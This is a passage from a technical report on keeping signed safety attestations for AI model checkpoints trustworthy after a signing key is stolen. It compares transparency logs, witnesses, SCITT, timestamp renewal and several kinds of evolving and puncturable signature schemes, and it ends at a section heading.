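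The log arranges its entries in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Here is one with seven entries, D1 to D7, where D4 is the laboratory's signed safety report:

```
                 R7
              /      \
         N1234        N567
         /   \        /   \
      N12    N34    N56    L7
      / \    / \    / \     |
     L1 L2  L3 L4  L5 L6   D7
     |  |   |  |   |  |
     D1 D2  D3 D4  D5 D6
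```

Each leaf is the hash of an entry, such as L4 = H(0 ‖ D4), and each node above the leaves is the hash of the two below it, such as N34 = H(1 ‖ L3 ‖ L4). The symbol ‖ joins two byte strings. The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off an inner node as an entry. The top hash, R7, is the root, which depends on every entry and is signed by the operator.

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the tree without requiring the reader to download the rest. For D4, the operator sends three hashes: L3, N12 and N567. The reader computes

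L4 = H(0 ‖ D4)

N34 = H(1 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)

N1234 = H(1 ‖ N12 ‖ N34)

R7 = H(1 ‖ N1234 ‖ N567)

and compares the result with the signed root. If they match, D4 is in the log. To fake a match for a different report, someone would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, which comes to at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, for *n* entries. A proof in a tree of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a billion entries, it needs 30.

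A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains all the old entries, unchanged and in the same order. When the laboratory registered its report in March, the log had four entries and its root was R4, the same value as N1234 above. A reader who saved R4 asks the operator for proof that the seven-entry log extends the four-entry one. The operator sends N567, and the reader checks that H(1 ‖ R4 ‖ N567) = R7. If the operator had altered D2 in the meantime, the left half of the tree would have a different hash and the check would fail.

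The proof is longer when the old log doesn't fill a complete subtree. To prove that a seven-entry log extends a three-entry one, the operator sends L3, L4, N12 and N567. The reader rebuilds the old root from N12 and L3, then uses all four hashes to rebuild the new one. Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit of one hash more than the base-2 logarithm of the new log's size, rounded up. A log of a million entries therefore needs at most 21 hashes.

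The tree does not record time. The operator attaches a time to what it signs and could lie about it, as a timestamp authority could. But saved roots limit how far the operator can lie. Anyone who kept R4 in March can show that the genuine report was in the log by then, and that a forgery added in June was not.

### Showing different logs to different readers

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log that agree on the first six entries. The seventh entry would be the forged safety report in the version shown to a customer and something harmless in the version shown to the laboratory. Each version has its own signed root, and every proof within it passes. The laboratory could watch its version for years without seeing the forgery. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that readers must treat each log as a trusted third party.

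If the customer and the laboratory compared roots, they would find two different signed roots for a log of seven entries, which would prove that the operator cheated. Independent witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness keeps the last root it approved and requires a consistency proof before it signs the next one. A witness that has signed the laboratory's root will refuse to sign the customer's, because no consistency proof can connect the two.

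A customer can then reject any root not signed by at least *q* of *n* named witnesses. Any two groups of *q* witnesses share at least 2*q* − *n* members, and the operator would need all the shared members to sign both versions. If four of five witnesses must sign, at least three would have to cheat. If only three must sign, one dishonest witness could be enough. This assumes that the laboratory and the customer use the same list of witnesses.

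It also assumes that the witnesses are separate organisations. Abak requires a witness to have a different identity and key from the signer, and requires the reader to have explicitly decided that the two are independent. A different key is not enough, because one organisation can hold many keys. In the example, five witnesses run by the laboratory's own cloud provider would be a poor choice.

### SCITT: a standard for signed statements

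Certificate Transparency covers website certificates. The equivalent for signed statements about products is SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9943 in June 2026. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, wrote it with software in mind but allow for other kinds of product. A laboratory could use it for a safety attestation as follows:

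1. The laboratory signs the attestation, including an identifier for itself and one for the subject, here the checkpoint.
2. It submits the signed statement to a transparency service, the organisation that runs the log.
3. The service verifies the signature and applies its registration policy, a set of published rules about what it accepts. The policy is itself an entry in the log, so auditors can check whether the service followed it.
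4. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.
5. The laboratory attaches the receipt to the attestation. A reader who already has the service's public key can check both without contacting the service.

The registration time is when the service added the statement. A reader with a trustworthy record of it can use it in place of *t* in the acceptance rule. The order of the log is weaker evidence of when issuers signed their statements, since Birkholz and colleagues warn that statements may enter the log in a different order.

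The laboratory, an outside evaluator and a security company can all register statements about a checkpoint under the same subject identifier, so a reader can look them all up together. The lookup can reveal an unwelcome attestation that a distributor has removed from a download. It would also show a backdated forgery, registered in June, beside the genuine report. The reader has to do the lookup even if a statement has a valid receipt, because the receipt stays valid after the signer corrects the statement.

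An issuer can choose which statements to register, so Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to accept a statement only if they can find a receipt for it from a service they trust. They also say that nobody can frame an issuer for a statement it did not make, as long as the issuer keeps control of its signing keys. That condition fails once a key is stolen. The receipt for the forged report would be valid, but it would prove only that someone with the laboratory's key had made the statement by the registration time.

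Registration also does not make a statement true. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) combines a signature, an RFC 3161 timestamp and a hash-tree log to protect records of what AI agents did. The system's checks rejected all three kinds of tampering in its tests, but no independent verifier has yet tried the procedure. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it.

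### Detection and prevention

A public log exposes a forged report only if the customer demands a receipt proving that the report was registered. The thief then has to put the forgery in the log, where the laboratory can find it. If the customer accepts any valid signature, the thief can send the forgery directly and never register it.

The log can serve the same purpose for the laboratory as Apple's notarization records did for OpenAI, but the laboratory still has to check it. It needs a list of everything it has signed, kept where the thief can't edit it, and a program that compares the list with new log entries under its key. With a daily check, it would have found the forgery of 15 June by the next day, instead of discovering the theft on 1 July.

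A customer who checks the forged report on 15 June, before anyone knows about the theft, has no *T* to apply. It would help to also reject any document whose written date is much earlier than its proven time. The forged report is dated 106 days before its registration, whereas Adams and colleagues advise getting a timestamp within minutes or hours of signing. This rule would catch the backdating immediately, but readers would still accept a forged report dated 15 June until the laboratory reports the theft.

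For that reason, logs are better described as a means of detection. Laurie and colleagues say that logs do not prevent false certificates from being issued. Monitoring alone can reveal a rogue insider's release only after the insider has signed it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which recommends a log for model signatures, therefore claims too much when it presents monitoring as a way to ensure that such an insider cannot release models in the company's name.

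### When someone steals the timestamp authority's key

A thief with the laboratory's key and the authority's key can sign a false report in June and make a token for it dated 1 March. Adams and colleagues accept that readers can no longer trust any token signed with the authority's key, even a genuine one. They suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, so that it can pick out forgeries, or that signers obtain tokens from two authorities. If readers insist on both tokens, the thief needs the laboratory's key and both authorities' keys to backdate a report.

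The authority's record helps only if the thief cannot add to it unnoticed. A log with witnesses protects better against this, because someone who steals the operator's key can sign a new root but cannot insert an entry among those from March without contradicting the roots that witnesses have already signed.

Birkholz and colleagues say that a transparency service can recover from a stolen receipt key by rolling its log back to a point before the compromise and issuing new receipts under a new key. This would discard genuine entries made after that point, and it would look like the kind of deletion witnesses are supposed to catch to any witness with a later root. The service would have to explain the rollback publicly and let signers register the lost statements again. The new registration times would be later than the original ones, so old receipts and witnessed roots would still be worth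 keeping.

Under RFC 3161, the reason given for revoking an authority's key also determines whether tokens made before the revocation remain valid. They do if the authority has shut down or replaced its key, but readers must reject them all if the key was compromised or the authority gives no reason. eMudhra gave closure as its reason when it couldn't rule out a leak. If a timestamp authority did the same, readers would continue to trust tokens that a thief might have made.

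### Renewing evidence before an algorithm fails

Evidence can also fail without a theft, if someone breaks the algorithm behind a signature or hash. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), published as RFC 4998, specifies a way to keep signed data credible for 30 years or more by adding a new timestamp that covers the old one while the old one is still sound.

If the signature algorithm behind the old token τ₁ is weakening, or the authority's certificate is about to expire, the archive obtains a new token τ₂ for H(τ₁), which doesn't require the original documents. The new token proves that τ₁ already existed when forging it was still infeasible. A reader later checks that each token was valid when the next one was made, and that the newest is valid today.

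A weakening hash function requires more work. If someone can produce two documents with the same hash, a timestamp on that hash no longer identifies one of them. The archive has to hash the documents and all their earlier tokens with a new function H′ and obtain a token for the combination:

τ₃ = token for H′(H′(document) ‖ H′(earlier tokens))

The signed manifest for a model release contains only SHA-256 hashes of the weights, so if SHA-256 were weakening, a new timestamp on the manifest alone would not be enough. Someone would have to rehash hundreds of gigabytes of weights with a stronger hash function, and could do so only if the original checkpoint still existed.

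The archive can cover many documents with one timestamp by putting their hashes in a tree and timestamping the root. Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptography library, already implements this, and its *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* supports both kinds of renewal.

Gondrom and colleagues list the theft of an authority's key among the reasons to renew a timestamp. Renewal works only if it happens before the theft, because afterwards a thief could make a backdated token and have it renewed along with the genuine ones. Since users may learn of a theft or a broken algorithm too late, their standard recommends keeping at least two sets of evidence that use different hash functions and come from authorities with different signature algorithms.

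Quantum computers are the main reason to plan for this now. A large enough machine could calculate an RSA or elliptic-curve signing key, including an Ed25519 key, from its public key. Anyone with such a machine could calculate the laboratory's key, as the researcher did with eMudhra's weak keys, and then sign as the laboratory with any date. They could also forge old timestamp tokens that relied on the same kind of mathematics.

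The acceptance rule still works if *T* is the date when such a machine first exists, but nobody may know that date until later, especially if the first owner keeps the machine secret. So the laboratory should renew its evidence well in advance, using a signature scheme designed to resist quantum attack, such as ML-DSA, which the US standards agency NIST approved in 2024. Known quantum attacks weaken SHA-256 much less, so a log's hash tree should still be reliable even if the signatures on its old roots can be forged. A root that many parties saved, or that a newspaper printed, would remain good evidence.

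### What a log reveals about unreleased models

Laboratories may object to public logs because an entry for each checkpoint and test result could alert competitors to a model months before its release. They can reduce this risk by logging a hash and keeping the document private. SCITT permits this, so the service never needs to receive the weights or the text of a safety report. When the laboratory publishes the report, anyone can hash it and find the earlier entry.

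A hash doesn't hide a document that an outsider can guess. Suppose each test result follows a fixed template and the only unknown is a score from 0.0 to 100.0. An outsider could write all 1,001 versions, hash each one and compare the hashes with those in the log. The laboratory can prevent this by adding a long random number to the document before hashing it, and revealing the number only when it publishes the document.

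The entry itself still reveals some information. A SCITT statement names its issuer and subject, so the laboratory should identify the subject by a meaningless code instead of the model's name. Competitors can still count the entries and see when they appear, and a burst of signatures may suggest an upcoming release. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who combines the log with data from related storage systems could work out the order in which a producer built, signed and uploaded its files.

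To hide this pattern, the laboratory could collect each day's hashes in a private tree and log only the root, at the same hour every day, including days when it signed nothing. It could later prove that a particular report was in the tree for 1 March without revealing the others. But outsiders would no longer know how many statements the laboratory had signed. It could sign ten versions of a safety report on 1 March, each with a different result, and in July publish whichever looked best, with a genuine timestamp from 1 March.

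Private batches also make it harder to detect a thief. If the public log contains only bare hashes, the laboratory can't tell which of them belong to forgeries made with its key. Each entry would have to identify the signing key, but then competitors could count the laboratory's signatures. A possible compromise is to let an auditor see the individual entries, including every version of a report, while the public sees only the daily roots. The laboratory's customers would then depend on the auditor to notice both forgeries and alternative versions the laboratory didn't publish.

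## Keys that change and erase their past

Timestamps and logs let a reader reject a backdated report after a thief has signed it, while a forward-secure signature scheme aims to stop the thief from signing it. The signer replaces its signing key at regular intervals and erases the old one, while the public key stays the same. Someone who copies the signing key in June can't use it to compute the key that signed in March.

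Anderson presented the idea of forward-secure signatures in a 1997 lecture, and Bellare and Miner formally defined it in 1999, according to *Efficient Generic Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods* (Malkin, Micciancio and Miner, 2002). The paper explains that changing the public key very often would also limit the damage from a leaked key, but each new public key would have to reach readers through a channel that is both public and trusted.

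### The definition

A forward-secure scheme divides time into *N* epochs, numbered from 0, and has four algorithms:

- KeyGen(*N*) makes the permanent public key *pk* and the first signing key *sk*₀.
- Update(*sk*ᵢ) computes the next signing key *sk*ᵢ₊₁ and erases *sk*ᵢ.
- Sign(*sk*ᵢ, *m*) makes a signature σ on *m* and attaches the epoch number *i*.
- Verify(*pk*, *m*, *i*, σ) accepts or rejects σ as a signature on *m* for epoch *i*.

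Bellare and Miner defined security as a game that an attacker should almost never win:

1. The attacker receives *pk* and can ask for signatures on any messages in the current epoch.
2. The attacker can have the signer move to the next epoch, as often as it likes, and ask for more signatures there.
3. In an epoch *b* of its choice, the attacker receives the signing key *sk*_b.
4. The attacker then produces a message *m*, an epoch *j* and a signature. It wins if *j* < *b*, the signature verifies for epoch *j*, and it never asked for a signature on *m* in that epoch.

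With an ordinary long-lived key, the attacker always wins, because the key it receives in step 3 is also the key for every earlier epoch. The definition does not cover security in epoch *b* or later, because anyone who has *sk*_b can run Update just as the owner can.

### Building one from a chain and a tree

A simple scheme needs only a hash function H and an ordinary signature scheme such as Ed25519. With weekly epochs and *N* = 1,024, one public key lasts nearly 20 years. The laboratory sets it up as follows:

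1. It picks a random seed *s*₀ and computes a chain of 1,024 seeds with *s*ᵢ₊₁ = H("next" ‖ *s*ᵢ).
2. It computes H("key" ‖ *s*ᵢ) for every epoch and uses the result as the random input for making an ordinary key pair (*sk*ᵢ, *pk*ᵢ).
3. It arranges the 1,024 public keys in a hash tree, like the one in a transparency log, and publishes the root *R* as its permanent public key.
4. It keeps *sk*₀, *s*₁ and the tree, and erases every other secret.

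```
s0 ----> s1 ----> s2 ----> ... ----> s1023
 |        |        |                   |
sk0      sk1      sk2                sk1023
pk0      pk1      pk2      ...       pk1023
  \________ hash tree, 10 levels _______/
                     |
                     R
```

Anyone can compute the chain from left to right, but going from right to left would require inverting the hash function. At the end of week *i*, the laboratory uses *s*ᵢ₊₁ to make the next signing key and seed, then erases *s*ᵢ₊₁ and *sk*ᵢ.

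A signature consists of the epoch number *i*, an ordinary signature made with *sk*ᵢ, the public key *pk*ᵢ and the 10 hashes that connect *pk*ᵢ to the root. The reader checks the ordinary signature, then computes the path up the tree and compares the result with *R*. The binary digits of *i* determine whether each hash goes on the left or the right, so a signature from epoch 22 fails if someone relabels it as epoch 8. The 10 hashes are 320 bytes. With Ed25519, the whole signature is about 416 bytes instead of 64, which is negligible compared with the size of a safety report.

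To forge a signature for epoch 8 in epoch 22, a thief would have to break Ed25519 without that epoch's key, find a different public key that hashes to the same place in the tree, or recover an old seed from a newer one, all of which should be infeasible. Krawczyk (2001) found in *Simple Forward-Secure Signatures From Any Signature Scheme* that the forward security of schemes he built from ordinary signatures follows directly from the unforgeability of the underlying scheme.

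In the earliest designs, the signer made all the key pairs at the start and deleted one secret key per epoch. For 1,024 Ed25519 keys, the secret keys would take only 32 kilobytes, so the chain does not save much space at this size. But it reduces the secret material to two short values, which are easier to keep inside a protected device. The tree takes about 64 kilobytes and isn't secret, but it still needs protection because anyone who damages it can stop the laboratory from signing.

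### The June theft with an evolving key

Suppose the example laboratory adopted this scheme on 1 January and signed the March report in epoch 8. On 10 June, the last day of epoch 22, the thief copies *sk*₂₂ and *s*₂₃. The table shows which dates the thief can now sign for, and how that changes if the theft really happened on 20 May.

| Date the thief wants to sign for | Epoch | Key copied on 10 June (epoch 22) | Key copied on 20 May (epoch 19) |
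|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 8 | Cannot sign | Cannot sign |
| 25 May | 20 | Cannot sign | Can sign |
| 5 June | 22 | Can sign | Can sign |
| 15 June | 23 | Can sign | Can sign |

The March report is safe even without a timestamp or a log. But the thief can sign documents dated 5 June, five days before the theft, because the laboratory would not have erased that week's key until the end of 10 June. Genuine documents from that week are therefore also in doubt. Daily epochs would shorten this period to a day, and 8,192 of them would last about 22 years and add three hashes to each signature.

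Malkin and colleagues suggest updating the key after every signature in some uses. Their example is an electronic chequebook in which each cheque's serial number is its epoch. If the chequebook is stolen, its owner can cancel the unused cheques without affecting those already issued. If a laboratory numbered its signed documents in the same way, someone who stole its key could forge only documents with serial numbers that the laboratory had not yet used. But the serial numbers would show only the order of the documents, not their dates.

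Partial revocation, which failed with an ordinary key, now works. The laboratory tells readers to reject signatures from epoch 22 onward, and the thief cannot sign for an earlier epoch. The laboratory still has to make a new chain, distribute a new root and re-sign the genuine correction notice of 20 June.

An evolving key also makes it harder for a dishonest signer to disown an old document by leaking its own key, a tactic that Malkin and colleagues point out. A leak in June casts no doubt on the March report. To disown that report, the laboratory would have to claim that the theft happened by early March or that it had failed to erase the March key.

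### Erasing every copy

The March report is safe only if the March key and every earlier seed no longer exist anywhere. Ordinary computers are poor at erasing data. Deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the disk until something overwrites them, and a solid-state drive may write the new data to a different place, leaving the old data intact. Snapshots of a virtual machine's memory and backups can also contain copies of the keys and seeds.

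A forgotten backup can do more harm than the theft of the live key. A thief who steals the June key can forge signatures for epochs 22 to 1,023, but one who finds a backup from 1 January containing *s*₁ and *sk*₀, even ten years later, can forge them for all 1,024 epochs, including the one used to sign the March report.

IPTF, a group in the Ethereum blockchain project that publishes designs for institutions, describes a similar chain and treats erasure as the part most likely to fail. If the power fails after a device writes the new secret but before it erases the old one, both may remain. IPTF therefore asks for transactional erasure, in which the device makes the whole change or none of it. It reports that manufacturers have shipped signing devices, including hardware security modules, with this step broken. Shorter epochs limit what a thief gets but create more chances for erasure to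 fail.

These requirements conflict with the usual advice to back up important keys. The laboratory could keep a second device that updates and erases in step with the first, though this doubles the number of places where erasure can fail. Or it could keep no backup and start a new chain if the device breaks, as IPTF recommends after a loss. The old signatures would still verify, because each contains its own path to the old root, but the laboratory would have to distribute a new root to its users.

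Outsiders can't confirm that a laboratory has erased an old key. The laboratory can invite witnesses or use a device whose maker certifies how it erases, but a copy made before the ceremony would leave no trace. An organization can also overlook a copy, as eMudhra did with the RSA secrets in its ceremony computer's memory. IPTF advises against using evolving keys where nobody can audit the erasure.

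### Agreeing on the epoch

The thief can still write "1 March" at the top of a false report and sign it in epoch 22. The signature will verify for epoch 22, which ran from 4 to 10 June. Readers will catch the forgery only if their software converts the epoch number into dates and rejects any document dated outside that range. The laboratory therefore has to publish its calendar of epochs along with the root, before any theft.

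The signing device also needs a reliable clock. If an attacker sets the clock 20 years ahead, the device could run through the whole chain and erase every key the laboratory still needs. IPTF says devices should refuse to jump to an epoch far in the future. If the clock stops, the device keeps its old key for months, and a thief can take it.

### Theft before the signing date

An evolving key can't protect documents signed after an unnoticed theft. Someone who copied the key in February, in epoch 5, can compute the epoch 8 key and sign a second March report. IPTF explicitly excludes a spy who captures a secret while it is still in use. So the laboratory still has to find out when the theft began, and getting that date wrong does the same harm as it does with timestamps.

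A second secret makes a copied key less useful. Libert, Quisquater and Yung worked on forward-secure schemes that also encrypt the stored key under a factor derived from a password. The device can update the encrypted key without the password, which is needed only for signing. An intruder who copies the disk can't sign without the password. This protects less against malware that stays on the machine and records the password when someone types it.

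### Schemes with no fixed end

In the simple scheme, the laboratory must choose the number of epochs and generate every key pair at the start. This is easy for 1,024 weekly epochs, but one epoch per minute for 20 years would need about 10.5 million key pairs and a tree of nearly 700 megabytes. Malkin and colleagues removed this limit by combining small schemes in two ways.

The sum of two signature schemes is a single scheme whose public key is the hash of their two public keys. The signer uses the first scheme until its epochs run out, then regenerates the second scheme's keys from a saved seed and erases the seed. Summing two schemes with 4 epochs each gives one with 8, and repeating this doubling gives a tree of schemes.

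The product nests one scheme inside another. In each epoch of the outer scheme, the signer creates a new copy of the inner scheme, signs its public key with the outer key and then updates the outer key. An outer scheme with 4 epochs and an inner scheme with 8 give 32 epochs in total.

The final design is a product in which each inner tree is larger than the one before. With 128 outer epochs, the inner trees have 1, 2, 4, 8 epochs and so on, for a total of 2¹²⁸ − 1, more than anyone could ever use. The signer builds each inner tree only shortly before it is needed. A signature contains two ordinary signatures, two public keys and a path through each tree.

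The March report, in epoch 8, falls in the inner tree with 8 leaves. Its signature would contain 7 hashes from the outer tree and 3 from the inner one. With Ed25519, the whole signature would be 512 bytes, compared with 416 in the simple scheme. By epoch 1,000, the inner path would have 9 hashes and the signature would be 704 bytes.

Malkin and colleagues estimated that setup for 1,000 epochs would take about 10¹⁰ elementary steps in their scheme, compared with 10¹⁵ in an earlier scheme by Itkis and Reyzin based on RSA-type mathematics. An update would take about 10⁸ steps, compared with 10¹¹. These estimates assume 1,000-bit numbers, which are too short for new systems today. Speed hardly matters for a laboratory that updates its key once a week, so the simple scheme would be enough.

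### Protecting later epochs with a helper

A forward-secure key exposes every epoch after the theft because the signer's machine contains everything needed for the next update. To protect later epochs as well, a second device has to supply something that the signer's machine lacks. In *Strong Key-Insulated Signature Schemes*, Dodis, Katz and colleagues (2003) describe how to build such a scheme from ordinary signatures:

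1. A helper device, which the laboratory might keep in a safe, holds a master signing key. The matching public key is permanent.
2. At the start of epoch *i*, the helper makes a fresh key pair, signs the new public key together with the number *i*, and passes everything to the signing machine.
3. The signing machine erases last week's key and signs the week's documents without further help.
4. A reader uses the permanent public key to check the helper's signature on the weekly key, then uses the weekly key to check the document.

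A thief who copies the signing machine's contents in epoch 22 can forge documents for epoch 22 and no other, because next week's key doesn't exist yet. But in this basic version, the helper could sign anything by itself. In what Dodis and colleagues call a strong scheme, the helper sends only part of each new key. The signing machine completes the key with its own secret, so the helper alone can't forge anything.

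The helper also has to verify who is requesting a key. If the signing machine stores the password for these requests, a thief can steal it along with the weekly key and then request every later key. Dodis and colleagues leave this check to a separate protocol. They suggest, for example, that a person enter the password each time and the machine never store it.

The main weakness of a key-insulated scheme is that its master key never changes. A thief who takes the signer's secrets in June and the helper's secrets two years later can combine them and sign for any epoch, including March. In that case, a plain forward-secure scheme would protect the March report better.

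Itkis and Reyzin (2002) proposed intrusion-resilient signatures in *SiBIR* to deal with this. The helper changes its secret every epoch. It can also send the signing machine a refresh message, which gives both machines new secrets that are incompatible with the old ones. The public key and epoch number stay the same. A copy of the signer's secrets taken in June then can't be combined with a later copy of the helper's. The table assumes weekly updates, each with a refresh.

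| What the thief takes | Forward-secure | Strong key-insulated | Intrusion-resilient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer's secrets in epoch 22 | Can forge for epoch 22 and later | Can forge for epoch 22 only | Can forge for epoch 22 only |
| Helper's secrets alone | No helper | Can forge nothing | Can forge nothing |
| Signer's secrets in epoch 22, helper's in epoch 100 | No helper | Can forge for every epoch | Can forge for epoch 22 only |
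| Both in epoch 22 | No helper | Can forge for every epoch | Can forge for epoch 22 and later |

A thief who copies the signer's secrets can keep them current indefinitely by reading every update and refresh message, but can no longer do so after missing one. *ProSiBIR* (Atzemoglou and Malkin, 2007) extended the model to several signers and several helpers.

Itkis and Reyzin argue that their scheme could remove the need to revoke certificates when a website proves its identity online. A visitor wants to know who is at the other end now, so a stolen key is useless to an impostor after the next update, which can come sooner than news of a revocation. This argument doesn't carry over to safety reports, because their readers routinely accept signatures from past epochs. Someone who stole the epoch 22 key can still forge documents for that week years later, so the laboratory still has to tell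 readers to distrust that key.

A dishonest signer also remains a problem. Dodis and colleagues consider it an advantage that an honest user can get an old key from the helper and sign documents for an earlier period. The same feature would let a laboratory backdate a statement in a safety report through the scheme's normal operation. A laboratory that adopts this design should build the helper so that it never issues keys for earlier periods.

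None of these designs protects the epoch in which the theft happens. *Secure Remote Attestation with Strong Key Insulation Guarantees* (Gurevin, Jin and colleagues, 2022) addresses a spy who can read everything inside a processor, including each key as it arrives. An isolated second processor supplies a new set of small keys for every signature. The main processor can read only the keys needed for that message, and the memory then erases the rest, so the spy learns only the keys used for that one signature.

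In tests, signing took 3.4 milliseconds and verification took 127.3 milliseconds. But each key depends on a fresh random number from the verifier. That suits a user who wants a live answer from a cloud server, but a laboratory can't exchange numbers with every future reader before it signs a published report.

### Hash-based signatures and the danger of reuse

Erasure doesn't protect an Ed25519 key against a large quantum computer, which could recalculate *sk*₈ from the *pk*₈ in the March signature. Since the chain-and-tree scheme works with any ordinary signature scheme, the laboratory could use ML-DSA for the weekly keys. With the smallest version of ML-DSA, a signature, its public key and the path would together take about 4 kilobytes.

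Another family of quantum-resistant schemes uses only hash functions and also has a key that changes. In the simplest kind, the signing key consists of two secret random numbers for each bit of a 256-bit hash, and the public key contains the hashes of all 512 numbers. To sign a document, the signer hashes it and reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the corresponding bit is 0 or 1. Each key can be used for only one signature. Schemes such as LMS and XMSS combine thousands or millions of more compact one-time keys in a hash tree, and the signer keeps a record of which ones it has used.

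Wiggers (2026) warns in *Hash-based Signatures*, a draft guide to managing this record, that signing two documents with the same one-time key allows forgeries. In the simple scheme, the two hashes differ in about half of their 256 bits, and the signer has revealed both numbers for each of those bits. A forger needs a document whose hash matches in the remaining 128 positions, and finding one is still infeasible. About 64 positions remain after three signatures and about 32 after four, when an ordinary computer can find a match by trying some 4 billion variations of a document. The compact schemes have a smaller safety margin.

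Reuse can happen without an attacker. If the signing device fails on Wednesday and staff restore Monday's backup, the restored record doesn't include the one-time keys used on Tuesday, so the device uses them again to sign new documents. The Internet Engineering Task Force published guidance on state and backups for these schemes in September 2026 as RFC 10033, *Hash-Based Signatures* (Wiggers, Bashiri and colleagues, 2026).

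*Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (Lie and Marsh, 2026) lists requirements for blockchain signers that would also suit a laboratory. The system should detect any return to an earlier state, and after a crash it should discard keys it might have used rather than risk using one twice. Two devices that share a key must also agree on which device uses which part. A laboratory with about a million one-time keys and 10,000 signatures a year could discard 1,000 keys after every crash and still sign for decades.

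Hash-based schemes become forward-secure in the same way as the simple scheme. If the device derives its one-time keys from an evolving chain and erases each after use, a thief can't forge signatures with the used keys. If it derives them all from one stored seed, a thief who copies the seed gets the used keys too. Signers who want to avoid keeping a record of used keys can choose SLH-DSA, a stateless hash-based scheme that NIST approved along with ML-DSA, but it gives no forward security when used with one long-lived key.

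### Giving up the power to sign one document

Evolving keys lose the ability to sign for a whole period at once. A puncturable signature scheme lets the owner remove a key's ability to sign a particular message, or every message that begins with a chosen prefix, while the key can still sign all other messages.

*Prefix Puncturable Signatures with Smaller Signing Key from HIBS* (Tezuka and Tanaka, 2026) describes a construction that arranges keys in a tree. Each key can produce the keys below it, but not those above or beside it. Each prefix is a leaf. To puncture a prefix, the owner makes keys for the branches that together cover every other leaf, then erases the key at the top. With 1,024 prefixes, the first puncture replaces one key with 10.

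If the prefixes are epoch numbers and the owner punctures each epoch as it ends, the scheme is forward-secure. When the owner punctures weekly epochs in order, the remaining leaves are always contiguous, and 10 or fewer keys can cover them.

Puncturing by document would be a more interesting use. Suppose every safety report has to begin with a 64-bit code computed from the checkpoint's hash and the words "safety report". After signing the March report, the laboratory punctures the key at that report's code. The thief who takes the key on 10 June can't use it to sign another safety report for that checkpoint, even one dated after the theft. No forward-secure scheme offers that, and neither do the designs with a helper if the thief takes the current key.

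Codes that long were impractical in some earlier designs. One design needed a separate key for every possible prefix, or about 18 quintillion keys for 64-bit prefixes. Another avoided this with a compact lookup structure called a Bloom filter, but it could leave a signer unable to sign documents the signer had never punctured. In Tezuka and Tanaka's construction, the number of keys grows at most in proportion to the prefix length times the number of punctures.

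Puncturing also prevents an honest laboratory from revising the March report under the same code. The laboratory would have to publish corrections as a different kind of document, which the thief could forge. Readers would also need software that rejects a safety report without the right code. Tezuka and Tanaka list blockchain protocols and data reporting by vehicles among the uses of prefix puncturable signatures, but no uses involving AI models.

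### Whether timestamps make forward security unnecessary

A reader who requires a trusted timestamp can already reject the backdated March report, so it isn't obvious why the laboratory should also change its key every week. The table compares an evolving key without timestamps to an ordinary key whose signatures all need a timestamp token.

| Situation | Evolving key, no timestamps | Ordinary key, timestamps required |
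|---|---|---|
| Thief backdates a report to March | Cannot sign it | Cannot get a March token |
| Thief signs a report dated 15 June | Accepted until the laboratory announces the theft | Accepted until the laboratory announces the theft |
| Laboratory backdates its own report | Possible if it secretly kept the old key | Token shows the later date |
| Genuine report signed earlier in the week of the theft | In doubt | Accepted if the token predates the theft |
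| Someone finds an old backup of the key | Thief can backdate | Thief still cannot get an old token |
| Laboratory never requested a token | Old reports stay credible | Old reports lose their proof |
| Thief also has the timestamp authority's key | Thief still cannot backdate | Thief can backdate |

The strongest argument for timestamps is that they don't depend on the laboratory's honesty. Forward security depends on the laboratory erasing its old keys, which only the laboratory can vouch for, and a laboratory that wants to improve its March report after the fact has a reason to keep the March key. Timestamps also work with the keys and file formats that laboratories already use, and they date documents to the second instead of the week.

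Forward security is better where outside evidence is missing. For example, two companies may exchange a confidential evaluation without any log, or a customer's software may never check for a timestamp token. The evolving key still prevents backdating in both cases, as long as the software checks the epoch. To backdate a document protected by both methods, an attacker has to obtain an erased key and corrupt the timestamp authority, which are largely unrelated failures.

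For published safety documents, timestamps should come first, because readers have more reason to doubt a laboratory's claims about its past than to doubt a well-chosen timestamping authority. Forward security is then most useful for the authority's key, because theft of an ordinary key would invalidate every token made with it. If the authority used an evolving key, someone who stole it in June couldn't forge tokens dated March, so tokens issued before the theft could stay valid.

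IPTF's worked example is an authority of this kind that signs proofs of existence and changes its key every week. A thief who stole the secret in week 12 could hash it to get week 13's and all the later ones, but the tokens from weeks 0 to 11 would be safe. IPTF acknowledges the risk to later secrets in its list of guarantees, although it also writes that the breach reveals only week 12's secret.

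### No known use for AI releases

No published scheme or deployment appears to apply forward-secure, key-insulated, intrusion-resilient or puncturable signatures to AI model releases or safety attestations. The nearest work concerns processors, blockchains and timestamp authorities. OMS, the usual format for signing models, has no documented option for a signing key that changes while the public key stays fixed.

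A laboratory could probably get most of the benefit by using ordinary certificates, as the earliest designs did. Once a year, it would make 52 key pairs, certify each for a single week with its own authority key, and then destroy the authority key. It would erase each weekly signing key when its week ended. Every signature would be a normal certificate-based signature, and the dates in the certificate would serve as the epoch.

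The obstacle is that software that checks certificates commonly rejects an expired one unless a timestamp shows that the signature predates the expiry. By July, the March certificate would have expired months earlier, so the reader's software would need a special rule to compare the date written in the report with the week the certificate covered.

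## Short-lived keys tied to an identity

A laboratory could replace those weekly certificates with ones that last a few minutes, and use each key to sign only one document. Sigstore's "keyless" signing works this way. For each signature, the signer proves its identity, receives a certificate for a new key, signs, and discards the key, so it stores no key between signatures. Users then check for an expected identity, such as the laboratory's release workflow (the automated steps that build and publish a release), instead of an expected public key.

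### The signing procedure

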